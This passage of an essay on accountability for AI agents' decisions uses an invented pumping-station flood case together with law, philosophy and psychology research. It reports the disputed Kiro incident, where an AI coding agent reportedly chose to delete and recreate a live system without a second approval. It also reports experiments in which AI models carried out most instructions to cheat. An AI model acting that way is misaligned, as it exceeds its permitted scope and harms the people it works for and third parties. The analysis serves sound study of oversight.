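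An agent can be accountable in a looser sense. Bovens's later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality that people value in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, the relation with a forum. An agent that keeps honest records and flags its assumptions has something like the virtue. Those habits would help the chief executive explain what happened, but she would still be the one who had to explain it.

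### Corporations and "electronic persons"

The example of companies suggests this conclusion is too quick. A company has no mind and can't feel shame, yet courts fine it and parliaments summon it. If lawyers can treat a company as answerable for its conduct, perhaps they could treat an AI agent the same way. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* describes a proposal to hold artificial agents directly liable, partly on the ground that people can treat any agent as if it had mental states.

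In 2017, the European Parliament recommended that the European Commission consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* describes the European Union as having given robots this status, but Parliament had only recommended considering it. The same article describes a proposed rule under which a developer's liability would fall as the robot's autonomy rose. This would give developers a strange incentive to make robots more autonomous to reduce their own liability.

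A company can answer for itself because people inside it can. Its directors attend the hearing, it pays the fine from its own money, and its staff worry about losing their jobs. An AI agent has none of these unless somebody supplies them. The law could give the agent a fund or an insurance policy that could compensate flooded shopkeepers, but a person would still have to speak for the agent, manage its fund and decide whether to change how it works. Legal personhood would therefore be a way to organise payment, and wouldn't give the committee a new party that could justify choosing autumn.

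The law can hold the people behind an AI agent responsible without treating the agent as a legal person. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a paper by the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, who treat an entity's legal status and the attribution of its conduct as separate questions. Courts already infer intent from behaviour and attribute employees' knowledge to companies. Gervais and Nay argue that courts could similarly attribute an agent's conduct to its developer, deployer or user, rather than to the agent itself.

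These objections are enough to rule out the agent as the party accountable for the flood. They apply to current agents and current law, so they don't prove that no machine could ever be accountable.

### The argument on the IBM slide

Some people conclude that an AI agent shouldn't make a decision if it can't be accountable for it. They often share a photograph of a page, supposedly from a 1979 internal IBM training course, which states that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision.

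The page's origin is uncertain. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a February 2017 Twitter post, whose author dated the page to 1979 and later said a 2019 flood had destroyed the original. IBM's archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The page may well be genuine, but the only evidence is one photograph and the word of the person who posted it.

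The argument deserves an answer whoever wrote it. As it stands, it lacks a premise:

1. Nobody can hold a computer accountable.
2. Whoever makes a management decision must also be the party that answers for it.

Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

The page leaves out the second premise, which does not hold in every case. When a delivery driver damages a wall at work, his employer usually has to answer to the wall's owner. A legal agent, such as a broker, binds her client when she signs a contract within her authority. In many parliamentary systems, a minister answers to parliament for decisions that civil servants made.

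A defender of the page could reply that drivers, brokers and civil servants can also answer for themselves. Animals are a better test, because a dog can't explain itself but its owner can still be liable when it bites. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a framework for AI that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain based on medieval English animal law. They classify a system by how dangerous it is and by whether a person or organisation can answer for it. They compare New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, to a Pomeranian, because it is low-risk and has a clear owner. They compare an AI system that ranks emergency patients to a pit bull, which has an owner but needs closer regulation. Medieval people tolerated wild foxes but killed wolves, which they considered both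 dangerous and beyond anyone's control.

A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024. According to Medsker and Virmani, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this defence and awarded Moffatt C$812.

The IBM argument is still partly right. A dog's owner has to justify keeping the dog off its lead, but nobody asks him to justify the dog's reasoning. Similarly, the chief executive could defend handing the schedule to the agent, for instance by showing that it had run ten other stations well, and still be unable to say why the generator should have waited until autumn. A resident who wants to know why the company put savings ahead of her street would not learn that from the agent's record elsewhere.

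The American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2023) describes the same loss for loan applicants. An applicant who gets a poor reason from a human adviser can challenge it or go to the adviser's supervisor, but an institution can dodge such challenges more easily when a computer decides.

A better version of the missing premise is that somebody must be able to justify each contested decision, and must have had enough control over it that it's fair for them to face the consequences. A computer could then make some management decisions. If an agent orders B under the council's £300,000 resolution, the councillors can defend that rate, and anyone can check that the agent applied it. The company in the flood case couldn't offer such a defence, because it had never decided how much a delay to the generator's service was worth.

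### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that, for some machines, there may be nobody with enough control to be fairly blamed for the harm they cause. He reasoned that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

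*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* lists three necessary conditions for responsibility: causal control over the outcome, a duty concerning it, and the capacity to bear responsibility. The agent controlled the generator's schedule but lacks that capacity. The company's staff have the capacity and the duty, but they may have lacked control over a choice they didn't know about, in which case neither the agent nor the staff meet all three conditions.

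Other philosophers think the gap is smaller or doesn't exist. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap, because holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. *Instrumental Robots* discusses Sven Nyholm's proposal that people should look to theories of acting together, because present AI systems act under human supervision. On that view, the company and its agent are more like a manager working with a subordinate than like two strangers.

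Control also comes in degrees. The company couldn't have predicted this particular delay, but it could have foreseen that an agent told to save money would sometimes cut maintenance too far, and it could have barred the agent from postponing work on safety equipment. Medsker and Virmani add that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from the people who chose its permissions and objectives. This argument applies well to a company that gave an agent too much freedom, but less well to one that tested its agent thoroughly, limited it sensibly and still had a failure of a kind nobody had seen before.

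In that last case there may be nobody to blame, but somebody can still be held accountable, because Bovens's definition doesn't require fault. The committee can summon the chief executive of a careful company, hear that she took every reasonable precaution and decide that the company should keep the contract. When nobody is to blame, fewer consequences would be fair, but the company still has to explain itself.

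### Many hands and five layers

More often, too many people are involved, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. A developer trained the agent's model, another firm built the scheduling tool, the company bought it, a manager set its budget and a technician connected it to the generator. Each could say that somebody else made the important choice. Staff also leave before their decisions go wrong, and Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct is often a mix of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

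Bovens describes four ways a forum, such as a committee, can hold a company to account. It can treat the company as a single actor and not ask who did what inside it. It can question the chief executive, who then questions her managers. It can hold any employee answerable for the whole company, which Bovens finds hard to defend morally except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person on their own contribution, which is fairest but requires the most evidence.

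Delegating to an AI agent makes little difference to the first approach, because the company is accountable whether a manager or a machine chose autumn. Delegation makes individual judgement harder, because the agent is one of the main contributors but can't be a party to that judgement.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, offers a way to trace the individual contributions. A conventional program follows steps that a person wrote. A machine-learning system receives data and a goal, and works out the steps itself. But a person still has to specify the goal before the learning begins, and Hilbert argues that people make further deliberate choices at every later stage. He sorts them into five layers, which an invented history of the maintenance agent can illustrate:

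| Layer | What people decide | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | What the system should optimise | The developer rewards the agent for finishing jobs cheaply |
| 1. Training and alignment | The data, design and feedback that shape its behaviour | The developer trains it on factory records, where a stopped pump floods nobody |
| 2. Deployment | Its use, instructions and safeguards | The company lets it reschedule safety equipment |
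| 3. User interaction | The specific request | A manager asks it to cut the year's spending by 10% |
| 4. Ratification and duty of care | How to monitor it and respond to harm | The company doesn't review the schedule before the storm season |

Hilbert then asks three questions that courts already use: whose decision it was (attribution), whether that decision led to the harm (causation), and how to divide the responsibility (apportionment). He would give a larger share to people whose intentions were more specific and who could better foresee the harm. In the table, the manager asked for a saving but didn't mention the generator, so his share might be smaller than that of whoever gave the agent control over safety equipment.

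The layers help with contested tradeoffs because they show where people set priorities, sometimes without noticing. Hilbert describes an American healthcare algorithm that helped decide who received extra care. Its designers had it optimise for patients' past healthcare costs instead of their health needs, which disadvantaged Black patients. A designer might have regarded using past costs as a technical choice at layer 0, but it determined whose needs were given priority.

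Hilbert's claim that the chain of human intention never breaks does not by itself refute Matthias, who could accept every row of the table and reply that nobody in it chose, or could have predicted, the delay to the generator. Hilbert accepts that unforeseeable behaviour reduces an actor's responsibility, so the two disagree mainly about how often such behaviour occurs. He also acknowledges that his framework leaves some problems open, including how to divide responsibility among many contributors and how to prove fault when a model is opaque.

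Camargo (2026) points out in *It Is Not My Code Anymore* that tracing a software defect back through a model's training adds to the defect's causal history but doesn't make everyone in that history responsible. To hold someone responsible, an investigator also needs to identify a duty that person had and find evidence connecting it to the failure. The person who labelled some of the agent's training data is part of the causal history, but she had no duty to protect the low street.

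### When the nearest person takes the blame

When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the person closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed despite having little control over the system. That person shields the system and the organisations behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

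Suppose the company had required a night technician to approve every schedule change. The agent proposes forty changes an hour, each described in one line, and in March he approves the one that delays work on the generator. After the flood, the company could say that a human had authorised the delay, even though he had 90 seconds to decide, no fault history to consult and a supervisor who disliked interruptions.

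Medsker and Virmani give three requirements for real oversight, and the technician's situation met none of them. He needed to know why the agent proposed the change, what data it had used and whether anyone could reverse the change. He needed enough time to judge the proposal. His refusal also needed to stop the agent automatically, without depending on a policy that the agent might ignore. By contrast, the maintenance manager who ignored the August warning had the information, time and authority to act, so he can't fairly claim to be a crumple zone just because a machine was involved.

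Companies, like individuals, can be held legally liable for failures that were mainly someone else's. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large AI developers in Britain have far too much freedom to pass liability to the firms that deploy their systems, even though those firms are often less able to spot the risks.

### The Kiro dispute

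A disruption at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, shows how hard it can be to apply these ideas from outside. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report from early 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system in mid-December 2025. They said Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers hadn't needed it.

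Amazon attributes the disruption to "user error", a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and denies that AI was the cause. It says any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The event affected one service, Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. In its public reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and doesn't address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

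Amazon employees told the newspaper that a second incident had involved another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

Some later accounts treat the disputed parts as settled. TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools* opens by claiming that Amazon believes its AI tools caused the outages, though Amazon had denied it. Medsker and Virmani state as fact that Kiro acted without asking for approval and that no human could have prevented the failure. They conclude that the engineer became a moral crumple zone. That may be true, but neither Amazon's reply nor The Decoder's article mentions any penalty for the engineer. Amazon later began requiring peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that people could have reduced the risk beforehand.

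The misconfigured role and the agent's choice could both have contributed. Excessive access would explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion over a smaller repair. If the report is accurate, that choice was a tradeoff, because rebuilding may give a cleaner result but risks a longer interruption. An engineer with the same access could have made the same choice, and nobody has published evidence on how often engineers do.

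"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro had broader permissions than expected, but somebody else may have granted them. In Hilbert's terms, the permissions and the missing approval fall under deployment, the engineer's request under user interaction, and the new peer review under duty of care. Amazon controlled the deployment and the safeguards, so it had to answer for the interruption whichever explanation is correct.

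Amazon answered to its internal review process for such events, whose reviewers can question engineers and require changes. The public's only forum was the press, which couldn't make Amazon release its review. The Financial Times had to rely on unnamed sources for its account of what Kiro did.

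## Why it matters who bears the consequences

Being accountable for a decision is different from bearing its consequences, which means losing something when it goes badly. For example, a chief executive may have to answer for a flood that never reached her house on the hill, while shopkeepers on the low street lose their stock even though they aren't accountable for the flood.

An AI agent that postpones a generator's service has no stock, house or salary to lose. Whether that matters depends on what people want the loss to achieve:

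| What the loss may do | At the pumping station | Who has to lose something |
|---|---|---|
| Give an incentive for care | A firm that pays for floods checks its generator | Whoever controls the decision, if they would mind the loss |
| Remove bad decision-makers over time | A firm with a string of floods loses its contracts | Nobody, if the town can simply replace the decider |
| Compensate victims | The shopkeepers get money to restock | Anybody with enough money |
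| Show people at risk that the decider shares their stake | The chief engineer buys a house on the low street | A person whom the residents can believe |

Only the incentive looks as if it might require the AI system itself to lose something.

### Skin in the game

About 3,800 years ago, the Babylonian code of Hammurabi required that a builder be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, consider this the best risk-management rule ever devised. A builder knows where he cut corners, and he can hide the defects in the foundations, where neither the client nor an inspector will look. They propose that anyone whose actions might harm others should be exposed to some of the damage.

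They don't require the person responsible to suffer the same kind of harm as the people affected. Losing money, or a reputation that affects future earnings, will do if the loss is big enough to deter. A helicopter mechanic should be ready to fly in machines he has repaired, but the maker of a cancer drug needn't take it unless he is ill.

The argument works best for rare disasters, because a manager can profit from a hidden risk for years before anything happens. Taleb and Sandis express this as a formula. Suppose a manager gets the same bonus every good year and loses his job after the first bad one. If F is the chance of a good year, he can expect F ÷ (1 − F) bonuses in the long run. With invented figures for two ways of saving the same amount on maintenance:

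| Where he saves | Yearly chance of a flood | Damage per flood | Average damage per year | Expected bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine pump repairs | 10% | £1 million | £100,000 | 9 |
| The backup generator | 1% | £50 million | £500,000 | 99 |

The manager does far better by neglecting the generator, although neglect costs the town five times as much on average. His formula doesn't include the size of the flood. Nobody stays in a job for 99 years, but a shorter career increases the temptation to neglect the generator, since a manager who leaves after five years has a 95% chance of leaving before the flood.

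Although bonuses don't motivate AI agents, a company can recreate the problem by judging agents on a short record. If it tests a hundred agents for a year and keeps those whose stations cost the least, it will tend to keep agents that skimp on generators, because about 99 in 100 of their stations will have stayed dry.

Taleb and Sandis also argue that exposure acts as a filter. A reckless driver eventually crashes and stops endangering other people. The filter can work on an AI agent that suffers nothing, because the company only has to stop using it. But somebody has to notice that the agent is bad, and a single station with a 1% yearly chance of flooding would take a century, on average, to flood once. An agent running 500 such stations would have about five floods a year, compared with two if each station had B's 0.4% chance. A national agency could spot the problem within a few years,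 but by then 500 towns would have been living with the same fault.

### A firm that can't pay

Under Hammurabi's code a builder could lose his life, but a company can lose no more than it owns. The American legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. A person or firm that cannot pay in full what a court awards is called "judgment proof".

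Suppose a flood on the low street would cause £20 million of damage, so L is 20. The town pays a firm a fixed fee to build and run a station, and the firm owes compensation for every flood, whether or not it was at fault. Choosing A over B saves the firm £1 million but leads to 0.18 more floods over 30 years.

| | Firm that can pay in full | Firm that can lose at most £4 million per flood |
|---|---|---|
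| Saving from choosing A | £1.0 million | £1.0 million |
| Extra expected flood damage | £3.6 million | £3.6 million |
| Extra expected liability for the firm | £3.6 million | £0.72 million |
| Choice | B | A |

The poorer firm is right that it gains £280,000 on average by choosing A, but the other £2.88 million of expected damage falls on the residents or whoever helps them. The £4 million limit slightly overstates what the firm would pay, because a firm ruined by one flood has nothing left for the next. If it can pay only once, its extra expected liability falls to about £0.59 million.

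The limit also makes the firm indifferent to what the station protects. If a hospital replaced the shops and L rose to 40, C would become the best station for the town, but the firm would still choose A. It would choose B only if it could lose more than about £5.6 million per flood.

Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would treat B as proper care, the poorer firm expects to pay nothing with B and £1.2 million with A (0.30 expected floods at £4 million each). Choosing A would save it only £1 million, so it chooses B. But the court can create this incentive only by deciding that B was the proper choice, which means settling the contested tradeoff itself.

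### An agent with nothing to lose

For an AI agent without assets, the limit is zero, so choosing A adds no liability, however many people live on the low street. But the agent doesn't keep the £1 million either. It chooses whatever its training and instructions favour, so the incentive has to apply to the people who set them.

If the owner has £20 million and must pay for floods, he has a reason to tell the agent to count each flood as a £20 million loss. An agent that follows this instruction will order B, even though it has nothing at stake itself. If the owner can lose only £4 million, he has a reason to tell the agent to use £4 million instead, and the same agent will order A.

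Shavell notes that extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that this party has assets and can control what the injurer does. With AI agents, the same party may not have both. A large developer could pay for the flood damage but may never have heard of the low street. The small company that runs the station knows the street well but might go bankrupt after one flood.

An insurer can supply the missing assets. If it charges the average cost of the floods it covers, 30 years of cover costs £6.0 million for A and £2.4 million for B. Including the price of the station, the total is £10.0 million for A and £7.4 million for B, so a firm that has to buy full cover chooses B.

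The poorer firm wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily unless it strongly disliked risk, because four-fifths of the premium for A would pay for damage that the firm could otherwise leave to the residents. That is the argument for making insurance compulsory. Admitting only firms with £20 million in assets would instead shut out some that could comfortably afford the £2.4 million premium. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the exclusion of firms as a drawback of both requirements, since compulsory insurance can also exclude those too poor to pay for it.

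Insurance can also make matters worse. If the insurer can't tell A from B and charges the same for both, the fully insured firm saves £1 million by choosing A. In Shavell's model, a firm takes no care at all if it must buy full cover and its insurer can't observe its precautions. An insurer can easily check which pumps are in the building, but not how well a firm trains its operators. An AI agent's permissions and maintenance logs may be easier to inspect than the habits of a night crew, but only if the company keeps them and shows them to the insurer.

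Some parties escape liability because nobody can find them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists should distinguish this problem from inability to pay. A rich owner with only a one-in-five chance of being traced faces an extra expected liability of £0.72 million for choosing A, the same as the firm with a £4 million limit. Victims of an AI agent whose owner is unknown would need a record of who was running it, because insurance wouldn't help them.

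### Compensation and a shared stake

The money to compensate the shopkeepers needn't come from whoever made the decision. It could come from a public fund or the shopkeepers' own insurance. But paying victims this way can weaken the incentive to take care. If the council promises to cover all flood losses and never recovers them from the operating company, the shops can reopen, but the company has no financial reason to service the generator.

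If the chief engineer moves her family to the low street, she gives the residents some evidence that she believes her own estimates of how often the pumps will fail. She also accepts a risk that she has imposed on them, which they may value as fair even if they learn nothing new about the pumps. A compensation fund can't do either of these things, and neither can a fine on an AI agent's account, unless the agent would mind the loss in some way that the residents could recognise. The people who chose the agent can still share the residents' risk.

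The engineer's move to the low street is less useful for a contested decision than it looks. She shares the residents' danger there and may start to weigh flood risk as they do. The pensioner on the hill, who helps pay for the station, could then reasonably complain that the engineer no longer shares his stake.

### Do people check a machine more carefully when they must answer for it?

AI agents often work under human supervision, so it matters whether having a stake in the outcome makes the supervisor more careful. Psychologists have studied this with older kinds of automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the other instruments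 never did.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Accepting a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias. The aid was still worth having, since students with it got 88.7 out of 100 events right, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

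In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. Students who were not held accountable made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but accountable students did not.

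The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained pilots using airline-style automation and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. None of these experiments made anyone pay for an accident, so they support requiring supervisors to explain themselves but provide little evidence about financial stakes.

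What people have to explain also matters. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of experiments and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It tends to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience also needs to have a legitimate reason to ask, and to care about accuracy and how people reached their decision. People who learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves are more likely to defend what they have already done.

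Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they decided, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for what happened. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that most experiments favour process accountability. People who answer for their process are less inclined to keep spending money on something that is failing, and they judge probabilities better. One exception is a set of experiments in which outcome accountability improved performance on tasks that required people to take in a pattern as a whole.

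Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over neatly to organisations. In most of the experiments, people who had to defend their process didn't know which process their judges preferred, so they had to think hard. Employees usually know which procedure is accepted and can follow it even if it is bad. In the experiments, people in the process group also tended to receive more respect, which may have helped them.

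For floods, though, outcomes alone are a poor guide, because A and B would both probably go a decade without a flood. A forum that waits for outcomes will mostly reward luck. It would do better to ask early how the company decided what a delay to the generator's service was worth, and to reserve penalties like Hammurabi's for people who hid the answer.

### Cheating through a machine

Delegating to a machine may also weaken the restraint people feel even without a threat of punishment. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report for them.

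| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the percentages were almost the same among those who did. The last figure should be read cautiously because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have scored about 14%. But Köbis and colleagues also found the differences between the methods in the reported rolls themselves, so the scoring doesn't explain them.

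The dial resembles an instruction to cut maintenance spending by 10%, which a manager can give without writing down that the generator's maintenance can wait. No participant faced a penalty under any method, so financial risk can't explain the differences between methods. Köbis and colleagues attribute them to the moral discomfort of cheating, which is lower for people who don't have to ask for it explicitly.

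In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. They didn't ask the AI for noticeably more cheating than they asked of humans. In a later experiment, where people declared income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they meant the AI to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than the human agent (85.0%).

Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though complying earned them more. In the die-roll task, three of the four AI models carried out 98% of these instructions, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In the tax task, the models complied about 60% of the time. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Explicitly forbidding the particular form of cheating at the end of the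 user's instructions reduced compliance most. General reminders about honesty reduced it less.

The human agents who refused gave up money to stay honest. A company that replaces such people with software loses a check it may not have known it had, and will have to write down what its staff would have refused to do.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people less selfish in a game where a group must contribute enough money between them to avoid a likely loss for everyone. The result might differ from the die-rolling one because these players shared the danger and the die-rollers didn't, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

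### When a stake distorts the decision

Someone who fears blame may choose the option that is easiest to defend. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with frequent lawsuits, David Studdert and colleagues found that 93% reported practising defensive medicine, such as ordering tests that patients didn't need. Florian Artinger and colleagues found similar behaviour among 950 managers in a public administration. Asked about their ten most important decisions of the past year, about 80% said they had protected themselves at least once by passing over the option they thought best for the organisation. Both studies rely on what people said about their own motives, though they had little obvious reason to exaggerate this failing.

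At the pumping station, a defensive official would build C even though, with L at 20, it costs the town £7.6 million in all and B costs £7.4 million. The town pays the difference, while a flood would end the official's career. He buys too much safety because he doesn't pay for the pumps, whereas a firm with limited liability buys too little because it doesn't pay for all the damage. Punishing him more harshly for a flood would only push him further towards C.

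Accountability can distort how people present evidence as well as what they decide. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable didn't always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable. An engineer who is accountable for a decision might likewise follow an AI system's recommendation against her own judgement because "the system advised it" would sound better at a hearing.

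Skin in the game also poorly describes how engineering became safe. Few structural engineers live under the bridges they design, and an engineer whose bridge fails after forty years may already be dead. Engineers do have reputations to lose, but Taleb and Sandis admit that reputation works badly when harm is delayed or hard to trace. Codes, load tests and independent checks work even if the designer has nothing at risk, which counts against Taleb and Sandis's claim that exposure is necessary. They concede that exposure may not be sufficient, citing research on overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result.

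Sometimes whoever decides should have no stake in the outcome. A judge who owns a shop on the low street, for example, should not hear the flood case. The shopkeeper wants C and the pensioner wants A largely because of where each lives, and a machine that lives nowhere might weigh their claims more evenly. But the weights it gives those claims would still have to come from somewhere, and the company that made or configured it may have a great deal at stake. When models steered programs towards their own providers' cloud services, the providers stood to gain even though the models did not.

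### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' joints, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rings too stiff. They recommended waiting until the seals reached 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous launch. NASA officials objected. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. A joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

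The managers were weighing a delay against a risk they couldn't quantify. Their company stood to lose money and reputation in a disaster, but it also wanted to keep NASA's business. A delay was certain to annoy NASA that night, while a disaster seemed unlikely. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. A larger fine might have changed their minds, or it might have seemed as remote as the disaster itself.

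Hammurabi's approach would have put the managers on board the shuttle, which would probably have stopped the launch if they had privately doubted the seals. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to regard damaged seals as normal, because shuttles kept returning safely. A manager who sincerely saw the damage as normal might well have agreed to fly.

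Someone with a personal stake might have looked harder at the evidence. In the discussion that evening, people compared only the flights with damaged seals and saw no clear link between damage and temperature. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights with seals below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

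Challenger's seven crew members had the most at stake in the launch, but nobody had told them about the engineers' objection. The senior officials who gave the final approval didn't know about it either. The commission that investigated the accident recommended that the mission commander, or a representative, attend future reviews that decide whether a shuttle is ready to fly.

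## Who answers for AI-assisted engineering under professional rules and law

Morton Thiokol's managers could approve the Challenger launch over their engineers' objections. American engineers who design public works usually have a stronger position, because state law requires a licensed engineer's seal on the plans. The seal is an ink or digital stamp with the engineer's name and licence number. A manager can overrule the engineer on the budget, but can't lawfully seal the plans without holding a licence and having been in charge of the work.

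Responsible charge is a legal term for a licensed engineer's active direction and control of engineering work from conception to completion. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) explains in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* that a state rule forbids anyone from sealing a plan unless they were in responsible charge of it.

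The seal therefore attests to who directed the work. It doesn't guarantee that a pumping station will never fail, so an engineer can properly seal B knowing that it has a 0.4% chance of a flood each year. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for architects, describes their seal as a personal attestation under a licence that the state can revoke. So a court may make the firm pay for a flood, and the licensing board may separately stop the engineer from practising.

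The invented town pays in pounds, which suggests it is in Britain, where there is no general equivalent of this system. Most British engineers can practise without a licence, though the law reserves some work, such as supervising large reservoirs, for engineers on official panels.

### A checked report and unchecked plans

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American membership body, publishes opinions on cases involving unnamed engineers. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* describes Case 24-2, which concerns "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer. A mentor had always reviewed Engineer A's drafts but had just retired. A client wanted a report on a newly recognised contaminant and plans for changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure, and Engineer A used AI to write first drafts of both.

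| | The report | The plans |
|---|---|---|
| How Engineer A checked it | Compared key facts with journal articles and searched for copied wording | Gave the plans a cursory review and adjusted some elements to the site |
| What the client found | Minor edits needed, and a text that read as if two people had written it | Misaligned dimensions, and no sign of key safety features that local regulations required |

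The Board found the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, but had also put the client's private information into an open tool without permission and left out required technical citations. The Board did not object to the drafting tool used for the plans, but it found that Engineer A had acted unethically by sealing them without keeping responsible charge of the tool and its output.

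Third, the Board concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, although the Board favours openness when AI plays a substantial part. But in its discussion, the Board argues that the AI's contribution did warrant disclosure, under the rule that engineers give credit where it is due, so either side of a dispute about disclosure could cite the opinion.

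The Board has ruled on new tools before. In Case 90-6 it allowed engineers to seal drawings from computer-aided design systems. In Case 98-3 an engineer bought a CD-ROM whose advertising promised that people who had never designed a highway could do so by pointing and clicking, then began offering design services with no experience in the field. The Board objected to that engineer's lack of competence. Engineer A, by contrast, was competent but failed to apply that competence to the plans.

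NSPE's definition of responsible charge matters more for AI than any of these verdicts. It requires an engineer to be actively engaged from conception to completion, and it excludes reviewing drawings after they are prepared without involvement in their design and development. A careful check at the end might have caught the missing safety features, but it would not have put Engineer A in responsible charge under this definition.

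The Board didn't apply that definition consistently. Engineer A had fed the client's information into the software for both documents, so the different verdicts seem to depend mostly on how thoroughly she checked each one. One possible justification is that much of the report stated facts, which an engineer can check against a journal, while a plan contains many choices whose alternatives don't appear on the drawing. The Board's comparison with supervising an intern is more useful. Under that comparison, the engineer sets guidelines and constraints beforehand, challenges the recommendation, and accepts it only once she understands it.

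### When the AI system has compared the options

Suppose the town's engineer asks an AI tool to design a pumping station. The tool generates 400 designs, drops 397 and shows her A, B and C. She checks every calculation in the three designs, the council picks B, and she seals the plans. Her checks may all be right, but she doesn't know why the tool dropped the other 397. It might have rejected a design that was cheaper and safer than B because it wrongly treated the old car park as land the council couldn't build on.

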